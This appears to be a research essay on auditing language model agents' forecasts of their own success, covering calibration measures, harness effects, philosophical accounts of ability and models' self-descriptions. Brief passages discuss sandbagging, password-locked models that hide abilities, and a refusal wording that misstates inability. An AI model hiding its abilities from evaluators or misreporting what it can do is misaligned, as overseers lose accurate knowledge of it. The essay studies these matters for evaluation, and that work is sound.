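# Capability audits for language model agents: how stating the task, tools and success criteria changes what a model says it can do

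## What a capability audit is and what it measures

A capability audit checks a language model's account of its own abilities against its performance. The auditor writes down the conditions of a task, asks the model how likely it is to succeed under them, lets it try, and compares the answer with the result. The conditions must be specific for this comparison to work. If asked "Can you fix bugs in software?", a model may well say yes, but no result could show that answer to be wrong, because some bugs are trivial and others go unfixed for years. The auditor could instead name a repository (the folder that holds a project's code) and one reported bug in it, let the model read files and run commands but not search the web, list the tests that must pass afterwards, and allow one attempt of up to thirty minutes. The model can then estimate its chance of success at, say, 65%, and the auditor can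 compare that estimate with the outcome. Because one outcome is weak evidence about a probability, the auditor needs results from many tasks of the same kind, such as fifty, to judge whether the model's estimates are accurate.

Few researchers use the term "capability audit". The evidence comes from work on self-prediction, calibration, tool use and agent evaluation, which covers overlapping questions in different terms. In all of these fields, it is easy to confuse the effect a stated condition can have on what the model claims with the effect it can have on what the model achieves. For example, permission to run a project's tests might raise the model's forecast from 65% to 80% without changing its success rate, or raise the success rate without changing the forecast.

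### Agents, tools and context

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. A language model agent is a model that runs in a loop with software that lets it act. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system similarly, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. To use one, the model writes a request in a set format, called a tool call. The software carries out the request and adds the output to the model's next input. This repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or the software stops the loop.

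A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. The context window is the maximum length of this text, counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Long jobs can overflow even a large window. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared small and large models on command-line tasks with a window of 256,000 tokens. One of the programs they used to run the models summarizes the history when fewer than 8,000 tokens remain, while another has no way of handling a nearly full window. The difference matters because the model keeps no memory between steps except what the software puts back into its context, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

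Engineers call this software the harness or the scaffold, and the same model can perform very differently in two different harnesses. Suvarna and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored an average of 43.1% in a harness built for small models and 25.0% in the general-purpose harness OpenHands. The far larger GLM-5.2 scored between 72.8% and 84.2% depending on the harness, and did best in the one where another small model, Tmax-9B, did worst. Zhang and colleagues cite a gap of 9.5 points between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs, and argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models.

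The effect of the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, varies and is sometimes small. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses and found that the model accounted for 2.7% of the variation in success and the harness for 0.3%, although one model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. Better models may depend less on the harness. In figures collected by the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The benchmark matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that agreement between harnesses in how they rank the same models is 0.15 on one web-browsing benchmark and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide margins of error. An auditor seldom knows beforehand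 how much the harness will matter, so it belongs in the written conditions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats an agent evaluation as a test of the harness and model together.

### The self-description, the forecast and the attempt

An audit compares a model's general self-description, its forecasts and its attempts. A general self-description is what the model says about its abilities when nobody has specified a task, for example that it is good at debugging Python. A forecast is the probability of success it states for a specified task. An attempt is an actual run of the agent, scored as a success or a failure by a rule chosen beforehand. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made the same distinctions when they tested whether models can predict their own behavior. They asked models about a kind of situation in the abstract, asked again while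 showing them the exact test items, and measured what the models did. Most of their tests concerned behavior, such as giving way to a user's pressure, so their results apply only partly to ability.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, write the forecast as a conditional probability:

P(agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I)

Here I stands for the information the model has when it is asked the question, and it matters a good deal. For forecasts made before the attempt began, Kaddour and colleagues let the model read the repository but not run or change anything, since a model that could try out solutions might anchor on its own unfinished one. Suvarna and colleagues supplied only the text of the task and asked for a number between 0 and 1. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable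 Of?*, also supplied only the text, told the model not to solve the problem yet, and ran the attempt separately. They turned off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved these short Python problems before giving its forecast.

A forecast has to be checked against actual attempts. On one task in *Blind Spots*, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both gave a forecast of 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The agent's closing message is not proof that an attempt succeeded. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

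The forecast and the attempt need to refer to the same task, and the specification secures this. It has six parts:

- The instructions are the text of the task, as the agent will receive it.
- The tools are the actions that the harness permits, such as reading files or running commands.
- The context is the information within the model's reach, including code, documents and the record of earlier steps.
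- The budget is the limit on time, tokens or tool calls; Barkan and colleagues allowed 70 tool calls in one experiment.
- The success criterion is the test, rule or judge that decides whether an attempt counts.
- The number of trials is how often the agent may try, and whether one success is enough (pass@k) or every try must succeed (pass^k).

The last item is there because an agent that succeeds on one run in ten can do the task in one sense but not in another. Gaps in the other items also cause problems. Anthropic describes how a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, can require a script without specifying where to save it, even though the tests check only one location. A competent agent may then fail because it saved the script elsewhere, so forecasting its success partly means forecasting whether it will guess the right location.

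### Four measures

Here, p is a forecast and y is the outcome, with y = 1 for success and y = 0 for failure. For example, a model might forecast the outcomes of four tasks and then try each task once.

| Task | Forecast p | Outcome y | (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Overconfidence is the mean forecast minus the success rate:

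overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

In the table this is 0.70 − 0.50, or +0.20. A negative value means underconfidence.

Errors in opposite directions cancel in that average. Calibration is the stricter property that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies at every level: of the tasks forecast at 80%, about 80% should succeed. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the forecasts into bins and averages the gap in each bin, ignoring its sign and weighting by the bin's share of the tasks:

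calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean forecast in bin b − success rate in bin b|

Four tasks are too few to group into bins, so this example uses twenty. The model gives ten tasks an 80% chance of success and the other ten a 40% chance, then completes six in each group. The mean forecast and the success rate are both 60%, so overconfidence is zero. But the forecast in each bin is off by 20 points, so the calibration error is 0.20.

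The Brier score is the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For the four tasks, the score is 1.06 / 4, or 0.265. A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster with no information can always get 0.25 by saying 50% every time, so the model in the table did slightly worse than that. When a task has many trials, Suvarna and colleagues compare its forecast with the outcome of each trial and average over all of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the score because it responds to both calibration and discrimination, and because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really holds. That work and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, both report one minus the score, so that higher is better. Anyone comparing published figures has to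 check whether higher or lower is better in each.

Discrimination is how well forecasts separate the tasks that succeed from those that fail. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the simplest way to compute it does without the curve. Take every pair made of one success and one failure, and count how often the success had the higher forecast:

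AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The table has four such pairs: A–B, A–D, C–B and C–D. Only C–B is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on the level of the forecasts, so halving every forecast in the table would leave it at 0.75.

When a model attempts each task several times, AUROC can mix the ability to distinguish hard tasks from easy ones with the ability to predict which attempts at the same task will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates the two. A single forecast made before the model starts a task can measure only the first ability, because every attempt at that task gets the same forecast.

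### The model that always says 70%

In a hypothetical set of ten tasks, seven will succeed. One model forecasts a 70% chance of success for every task. Another forecasts 90% for the seven that will succeed and 20% for the three that will fail.

| | Always 70% | 90% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Calibration error | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.019 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 |

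The constant forecast is better calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which three tasks to hand to a person, because it gives all ten the same probability. The forecasts of 90% and 20% are somewhat underconfident, but they correctly identify the three failures.

Some models give constant or nearly constant forecasts in practice. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback in each subject. It answered 0% every time, so its forecasts could not be correlated with its behavior. Among the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before starting averaged 99%, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks, and its AUROC was 0.53. A model that always forecasts p and succeeds at rate s has a Brier score of (p − s)² + s(1 − s). With p = 0.99 and s = 0.22, that is 0.76, close to Gemini's measured score of 0.77, so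 its forecasts contained little information about which tasks it would solve.

The same formula gives a baseline for other models: a constant forecast equal to the success rate s scores s(1 − s). In *Blind Spots*, GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score of the three models, 0.21 on the easier benchmark, where it succeeded 72.8% of the time. A constant forecast of 73% would have scored slightly better, at 0.20. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because nobody knows the success rate before the first attempt, but it shows that a forecaster can get a respectable Brier score without knowing anything about individual tasks.

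Forecasting a 70% chance of success for every task would be right only if every task had that same chance, and real tasks differ too much for that. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation between success and failure, more than ten times the share due to differences between models, so there is variation between tasks that a forecast could predict.

### Who uses these judgments

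A capability audit is most obviously useful to someone deciding whether to delegate a job. Kaddour and colleagues open with the example of a software engineer who wants a fault in a login service repaired. One agent estimates a 72% chance of success before work starts, a second estimates 78% halfway through, and a third estimates 92% after reviewing the finished repair. A fourth, told to look for faults, still estimates 85%, but the repair fails. If the engineer had known how earlier forecasts from the same model turned out, she could have discounted all four.

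An agent can also use its own forecast to decide whether to start, how much effort to spend, or whether to ask a person or a stronger model for help. If success gains g and failure loses c, starting has a positive expected return when the probability of success, p, is above c / (g + c). Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid a dollar for correct code and charged a dollar for wrong code, which puts the threshold at 50%. Half the contracts were within the models' ability. A perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered, while a model that always forecasts 70% and follows the rule would accept every contract and break even.

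Evaluators have their own reason to measure how well a model predicts what it can do. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model could hide its strength by hitting a chosen low score, called sandbagging, only if it could predict which questions it can answer. An overconfident model would fail some questions on purpose and others by accident, so it would score below its target, and an evaluator might notice.

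These users have no standard procedure to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of governments that work on AI measurement, gives detailed advice on automated tests of models but leaves the special problems of agents to other documents. The wording of the forecast question also varies. Barkan and colleagues warned their models that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake", while Suvarna and colleagues gave no warning. Any difference between the two studies' overconfidence figures may therefore come partly from the wording of the question rather than the models.

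## What it means to say that a model can do a task

An agent's success or failure on a single attempt doesn't settle whether it can do the task. A model that prints random text will occasionally print the right answer, and a competent model will fail if the software cuts off its output halfway. Anyone testing a claim about ability has to decide which successes and failures count as evidence. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it trying. Their sense of "trying" does not require the model to have intentions.

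### Success when the model tries

The claims they analyze have the form "model M is able to φ", where φ is an activity. To test such a claim, an evaluator chooses particular instances of φ, called queries, and a rule for what counts as success on each. If φ is adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers and success is printing their sum. Poorly chosen queries test a different ability. In their running example, Kevin is supposed to be able to detect forged Ming vases. A test on Yuan vases would be evidence of this ability only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough.

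Harding and Sharadin use M to mean the trained network alone. They treat everything around it as background conditions, including the prompt, the rule for choosing each next token, any content filters, and any outside program that acts on the output. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. As a guide, they suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model, and that very elaborate software around a model may amount to a new model. By that guide, an ability claim can be about an agent as a whole if the agent always runs in the same harness.

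They then set three requirements for a definition. One is that an ability must be reliable. They imagine a model called UNIFORM, which picks every token at random whatever the input. It could produce any text that a language model produces, but hardly any ability claim is true of it. Another requirement is that a model can perform badly and still have the ability, just as Kevin doesn't lose his expertise when somebody dims the lights. Models' scores change with the prompt, the sampling rule and even how the text is split into tokens, and it would be odd to say that the underlying ability changes each time.

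A simple definition that meets both requirements is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds at it under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning work with something like this. They object that success can be a coincidence, and their third requirement is that a definition exclude such cases. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model prints the right answer without doing the addition. Real cases are less obvious. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises, largely because it relied on shortcuts such as overlapping words. GPT-4 had memorized most of a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers were using to test causal reasoning.

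Their own definition adds a condition to exclude such cases:

A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across queries, the model succeeds at the task whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task.

A model counts as trying to do a task if its output changes when the input changes in a way that matters for the task, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter. To test this for addition, an evaluator can replace 23 with 24, which should change the answer, and then replace "+" with "plus", which should not. A model instructed to print 57 fails the first check because its answer stays the same. A model instructed to print a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second because its answer changes anyway. A model that passes both checks is trying to do the task, but its answer can still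 be wrong.

This test is rough, as they acknowledge. In translation, nearly every change to the input matters, so the evaluator has no irrelevant change to make. They also accept evidence about what the network's internal states represent, because no behavioral test can separate two abilities that always produce the same output.

In practice, an evaluator would run many queries under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail a preselected test of whether the model tried, and see whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest. Discarding outputs can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose model A refuses 60 of 100 tasks, tries the other 40 and completes 36, while model B tries all 100 and also completes 36. Both complete 36% of all the tasks, but A completes 90% of the tasks it tries and B only 36%.

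success rate = share of tasks tried × success rate when trying

Model A attempts 40% of the tasks and succeeds at 90% of those, while model B attempts all of them and succeeds at 36%. A forecast of 36% would be accurate for both, since a forecast concerns what will happen. The two records are very different as evidence of ability, but A's 90% deserves some suspicion because A may have tried only the easy tasks. Harding and Sharadin warn against making ability claims about models that try on a narrow range of queries.

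A model's results can be treated as the share of tasks it tries multiplied by its success rate on those it tries, and methods for changing the results can be sorted by which factor they affect. On this account, worked examples in the prompt partly affect the share tried, by making clear which task the model should perform. Prompting a model to reason step by step affects its success rate when it tries. Training on human preferences, which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests, mostly lowers the share tried and leaves the ability in place. That would explain why a clever prompt or a little further training can bring the behavior back.

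### The conditional analysis and its counterexamples

The conditional analysis of human ability holds that a person has the ability to do A if and only if she would do A if she tried. David Hume suggested something close to it in 1748, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out the objections that have made most philosophers wary of it. A good golfer who misses an easy putt has tried and failed, so the conditional is false, but she surely has the ability to make such putts. In Keith Lehrer's example from 1968, a man with a pathological aversion to red candy would take a piece if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it, so he seems unable to take one even though the conditional is true.

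The candy example, unlike the missed putt, is a problem for a definition that requires only reliable success. Suppose refusal training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to write hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin concede this and say they could adopt a fix from *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016). On that view, a person can do A if there is some action practically available to her such that she does A if she tries to do that action. For a language model, an action would be available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

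The repair is disputed. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) argues that it does not escape Lehrer's objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "practically available" is already close to the notion of ability it is meant to explain. The repair has another problem when applied to language models. If availability depends on how likely the model is to produce something, then what a model can do depends partly on what it tends to do, and the conditional was meant to distinguish the two. Auditors can set this problem aside for now, because perfect refusal training is still hypothetical.

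Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, defines ability by a proportion of successes instead of a conditional. An agent has an ability if it succeeds in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to act. This is close to what an auditor estimates with a sample of tasks, and it makes explicit the need to choose which situations are relevant and what proportion is enough. Jaster argues that context determines what proportion is enough. If someone needs a car moved across an empty parking lot, a woman who has driven once or twice may truly say that she can drive, but she may also truly deny it if the car has to cross a crowded city.

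### General and specific abilities

A trained tennis player who has no racquet and is miles from the nearest court can still serve in the sense that she has the general ability. She lacks the specific ability, which also requires that nothing prevent her from serving now. A general ability takes more than one lucky success. Jaster recounts Tony Honoré's observation that a typist who claims sixty words a minute means that she normally manages it when she tries. Some words, such as "feasible", have only the specific sense. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that it isn't feasible for him to play the piano while locked in a cell without one, whatever his general ability.

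A forecast in an audit is about a specific ability, namely what the model can do with one harness, one set of tools and one budget, whereas a general self-description is usually about a general ability. A model can therefore be right to describe itself as good at debugging Python and also right to forecast a 5% chance of success in a set-up where it cannot open the files.

People also confuse whether a model can do a task with whether it is willing or permitted to do it. An online shop that wants an agent to issue refunds needs to find out at least four things.

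| Question | What settles it | How the answer could be no |
|---|---|---|
| Can it issue refunds? | Its success when it tries, in a suitable set-up | It often refunds the wrong amount |
| Will it? | How often it tries in the shop's set-up | It refuses, or hands the case to a person |
| May it? | The shop's rules and the law | Only staff may refund more than $100 |
| Has it the means now? | The tools and access it has today | The payment system is offline |

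Any of these could explain why a refund never arrives. The agent's own words may not help much in identifying the cause, because a model can write "I can't" when "I won't" would be accurate.

### Five hard cases

Suppose an agent repairs a certain bug once in a hundred runs. Anthony Kenny discusses a similar case, a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life, and denies that the player has the ability to hit it. In *Ability and Possibility*, Schwarz argues that ability statements are ambiguous in such cases, with one reading on which an accidental success is enough and another on which it isn't. Someone who delegates a repair needs the stronger reading, but someone worried about hate speech may need the weaker one, since a single case can do harm. Harding and Sharadin accordingly let the threshold for reliability vary with the capability. Repeating the task doesn't guarantee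 a success, because a hundred independent runs with a 1% chance of success each will all fail 37% of the time.

Their definition is loose enough that it could count a model as able to multiply long numbers even if it succeeds only with a calculator. It requires success under *some* set of background conditions, and those could include a calculator. The behavioral test doesn't exclude this case either, because the answer still changes when a digit changes and stays the same when the question is reworded. It is sensible to specify whether a claim is about the agent or the network. The agent with a calculator can multiply, but whether the network can do so unaided is a separate claim that needs a test without tools. The unaided skill would matter to an arithmetic teacher but not to an accountant's client.

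Hints are harder to judge because they range from clarifying a task to doing it. "The repair must also work on older versions of Python" clarifies what success requires. "The fault is in line 212, where the program compares the token before decoding it" gives the agent most of the diagnosis. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any procedure that turns a query into an input, so even a hint written separately for each task would qualify. They rely on the trying condition to rule out prompts that merely give the model an answer to repeat, but this doesn't settle how to treat hints that give part of the solution. It helps to check whether the same hint works on new tasks. If "run the tests before you finish" helps with fifty different bugs, it draws out a general ability to repair them. If someone who has already found the fault must write each hint, the agent has shown only that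 it can finish a repair.

If an administrator switches off an agent's browser for the day, the agent keeps its general ability to search the web but loses the specific ability to search it that day. The forecast for that day's web searches should therefore fall to about zero, even though the neural network hasn't changed. Harding and Sharadin reason in the same way about an imaginary content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability to produce such output, but the filtered system lacks it.

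Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, changes the network. A person who could learn Finnish cannot yet speak it, and likewise a model that could succeed at a task after fine-tuning may not be able to do it now. Harding and Sharadin treat the model before and after fine-tuning as two different models. They add that if very little training is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, and they suggest that the computing power required could measure how hard an ability is to bring out. However, it is hard to tell whether the training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one.

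*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) avoids this difficulty by using models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, so the researchers knew the abilities were there. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore them without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a judgment of each answer's quality, often worked too but was less reliable.

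### The elicitation gap

Hidden abilities are an extreme case of the elicitation gap, the common difference between what a model achieves under one set-up and what it achieves under a better one. Qwen3.5-9B scored 18.1 points higher with the harness built for small models than with the general-purpose harness, so an evaluator who had used only the general-purpose harness would have badly underrated it. The higher score is only the best reported for the model in that comparison, so the true gap may be larger.

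On the definition above, a model can do a task if some suitable set-up exists, so finding one proves the ability, but failure under one set-up does not prove inability. The last step of Harding and Sharadin's procedure declares a model unable if no set of conditions works, which is a stronger conclusion than any finite search can support. An evaluator who has tried four prompts and two harnesses can report that none of them worked. How much that counts against the model depends on how different the prompts and harnesses were and how hard the evaluator tried to improve them.

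Sometimes a model does badly on a test because of how the test is scored. Harding and Sharadin mention that GPT-4 seemed to get worse at coding between updates because it had changed how it formatted its code, and the test could not handle the new format. They conclude that a fair comparison of two models should test each under the conditions that suit it best. HELM, a large set of benchmarks, instead uses the same prompts for every model and treats prompting as the user's responsibility. The choice depends on the purpose of the test. A buyer who will write one prompt and keep it needs to know how the model performs with that prompt, while a safety evaluator needs to know what a determined user could get the model to do.

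*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study, tested how well different methods find abilities that models are known to have. The models were trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Some were standard password-locked models, and others were trained with a new method, based on circuit-breaking, that makes the hidden ability harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, but activation steering, which alters a network's internal signals while it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered what circuit-breaking had hidden. The study recommends fine-tuning wherever possible and found signs that combining methods helps.

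These locks are artificial, and *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* cautions that they differ from natural failures. The experiments show that careful prompting can miss an ability that a model has, but they don't measure how often this happens with ordinary models. A user who cannot fine-tune the model also can't currently use an ability that only fine-tuning would bring out.

### "With typical tool access"

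Capability claims in published research often state some conditions and leave the reader to infer others. In *Execution and Evaluation*, the economist Gan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 19,265 task statements from O\*NET, a US database that describes occupations by the tasks they involve. A rating of 100 means one of today's leading models, given "typical tool access", could do the whole task as well as a professional, and 0 means it could not. "Compute payment schedules" received 95, "Review manuscripts for publication in books and professional journals" 82, and "Clean shelves, counters, and tables" 2.

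The rule usefully ties the rating to the date of the scoring run, requires the whole task, and separates "can" from "may" by setting aside law, licensing, accountability and cost. But Gan's description of the rule does not list the typical tools or give a time limit, number of attempts or test of professional quality. These omissions hardly matter for some tasks, such as wiping a shelf, where no browser would help a language model. They matter a great deal for reviewing the manuscripts, because a model that can search the literature is better able to judge originality than one that has only the text, and publishers differ about what a competent review is.

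No model attempted the tasks, so the ratings are judgments about frontier models in general that nobody checked against results. Intermediate ratings stand for partial completion or substantial human involvement, so an 82 is not a probability of success. Gan checked a different rating, of how much of each task is producing something rather than judging it, against four human coders on 200 statements. The evidence for the capability rating is weaker. Averaged by occupation, the rating correlates 0.80 with an early-2023 measure of exposure to GPT-4 among white-collar occupations, and 0.48 with the observed use of AI in them.

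The vagueness may matter little for comparing occupations, which is what Gan needs, because many ratings would rise together if the rater assumed generous tools throughout. But an auditor who wanted to check the 82 would first have to write the missing conditions, and two auditors could write different conditions and reach different results without either making a mistake.

### Whether a claim without conditions can be true

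A capability statement that leaves out its conditions may have no definite truth value. According to Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, to say that something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and context determines which. *Contextualism and Ability* illustrates this with the sentence "David can speak Finnish." It is true if we hold fixed only the facts about his larynx and nervous system, as we do when comparing him with an ape, but false if we also hold fixed that he has never learned the language. Without a context, nothing determines which facts to hold fixed. "This model can repair software" seems to have the same problem, since listeners may have in mind a chat window or an agent with a terminal and eight hours to work.

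The natural reply is that ordinary ability claims come with default conditions that listeners share. When Honoré's typist says she can type, we assume she means on a working typewriter, with both hands, in a language she knows, and her claim is plainly true or false. The reply is stronger because no list of conditions is ever complete. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, observed that crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars, that the oars must be unbroken and fit the rowlocks, and that anyone can go on adding requirements. Similarly, the specification of a bug repair leaves out the requirement that the power stay on. If a missing condition always made a claim neither true nor false, no capability claim would be true or false, including those an auditor has written out carefully.

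Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, finds a related weakness in Lewis's account. No fact about an ape's larynx logically contradicts the claim that the ape speaks Finnish, so if "compatible" means logically compatible, the account wrongly implies that the ape can speak it. Something beyond the stated facts, such as how larynxes work, has to rule it out. The written conditions in an audit don't entail the result either, so the agent has to attempt the task.

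An unconditioned claim can also make sense without shared defaults. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, such a claim means that the model would succeed reliably under *some* suitable set of conditions. That is either true or false, at least once we have settled what counts as success and as reliable. But the claim is very hard to refute, and it is little help to an engineer who has one particular set-up.

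So the sweeping thesis is false, but appealing to shared defaults works much better for typists than for agents. Typists have used similar machines for a long time, and their listeners know roughly what those machines are. Agents' tools differ from one product to the next and change within months, and people have not agreed on what a phrase like "typical tool access" means.

How much it matters to state the set-up depends on the task. To check, an auditor can write down two set-ups that reasonable listeners might assume and ask whether the verdict would be the same in both. A language model without a body fails to clean shelves in either, so "it can't clean shelves" needs no further conditions. But "Qwen3.5-9B can do at least a third of these command-line tasks" is true in the harness where it averaged 43.1% and false in the one where it averaged 25.0%, so that claim can't be tested until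 someone names the harness.

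## What models say about their abilities when no task is specified

When a user asks a chatbot "What are you good at?" without specifying a task, the answer has to come from the model's training or the text in its context. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) lists three things that a self-report might draw on: access to the model's own internal states, cues in the prompt, and general knowledge of how language models behave. Its benchmark scores whether a report is correct, regardless of which of these produced it. The source matters for a general self-description because general knowledge of language models is mostly about other models.

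### Where the answers come from

Much of that knowledge comes from text about earlier models. The Atlantic's *ChatGPT Has Impostor Syndrome* reports that in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4, a journalist asked ChatGPT whether GPT-4 could process images. ChatGPT said no, although it was running on GPT-4 and image input had been the highlight of the launch. Its training text ended in September 2021 and covered only GPT-4's predecessors.

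The first chatbots had little basis for describing their own abilities. As *LLMs roleplay characters* points out, their training text described fictional robots but no assistant like the one they had to play. Today's models are trained on a great deal of text about language models, and some evidence suggests that they behave like the models it describes. But this text goes out of date quickly. Using a quiz about daily news events, *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* estimated in September 2026 that every Anthropic model from Claude Opus 4.7 onward came from a training run whose data ended in late December 2025. By the time of that estimate, those models had missed about eight months of writing about AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median stay of about seven weeks at the top of one capability ranking. At that pace, the top model would have changed four or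 five times in those eight months.

Developers also train models in how an assistant should speak, and some of this training blurs the difference between "can't" and "won't". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow written rules of behavior, quotes a rule for OpenAI's models that a refusal should normally be a short apology and "a brief statement of inability to comply with the request". The rule also forbids preaching. When a user asked for a message impersonating a recruiter to deceive someone, GPT-4.1 followed the rule by replying "Sorry, I can't assist with that request". Claude 3.7 wrote that it "cannot and will not" help and explained what was wrong with the request, and Gemini 2 called the request dangerous and unethical. Both broke the rule by sounding judgmental. GPT-4.1's reply was the most misleading of the three about ability, because the model could presumably have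 written the message.

The rule appears to come from an edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the document a target that OpenAI trains toward and admits that the company's models don't yet follow it perfectly. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent, that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior. They take a different line on refusals, wanting Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector", which may keep its reasons to itself but should be open that it isn't helping (quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). By that standard, Claude would be wrong to say "I can't" when it means "I won't".

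A third influence is the system prompt, the text that a company running a chatbot puts before the user's message. In an ordinary chat app, it usually gives the model its name and version. It can also change how the model acts. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model to adopt a different idea of what it is can shift its behavior as much as giving it different goals. The same model may therefore describe its abilities differently in two apps, even if it has the same tools in both.

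Researchers disagree about whether models also have some inner access to facts about themselves. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarizes experiments in which models accurately described behaviors they had learned in training, and concludes that self-reports are not entirely invented. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of experiments on whether models can detect concepts that researchers insert into their internal activity, and called the results "fairly messy" because other factors can explain much of the apparent success. Even the favorable findings mostly concern habits and internal states, and a model that can report its habit of giving cautious answers may still be unable to say how hard a bug it can fix. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that even what models say about their own behavior mostly reflects a theory of AI assistants in general.

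### How current models rate themselves

In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, "Which AI model do you think you are?" Variengien describes this as a quick experiment. The models had no system prompt to reveal the answer, and they could give several guesses, each with a probability. They correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier, such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

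When Variengien had models estimate their own score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many measures of performance into one number, recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Anthropic offers them for different kinds of work. According to thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the company recommends Haiku 5.5 for the simplest high-volume jobs, such as sorting and extracting text, while Fable 5.2 is the model to use for very difficult, complex or long tasks.

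A low guess on this index may not mean that a model misjudges its own abilities. It could predict exactly which bugs it can fix but lack information about how the index converts such results into points, or what other recent models have scored. But that wouldn't explain why Fable and Haiku gave similar estimates. If both judged their own skill accurately and misunderstood the scale in the same way, both estimates would be too low, but Fable's would still be clearly higher. So even if the low estimates are excusable, they don't distinguish a strong model from a much weaker one.

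Variengien also gave models free access to the web and let them write code to test their own capabilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came from models finding out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released later. The models may have failed to use good evidence about themselves. Alternatively, the tests they devised may have been too easy to tell a strong model from a weak one, or they may have had no way to convert a test result into points on the index.

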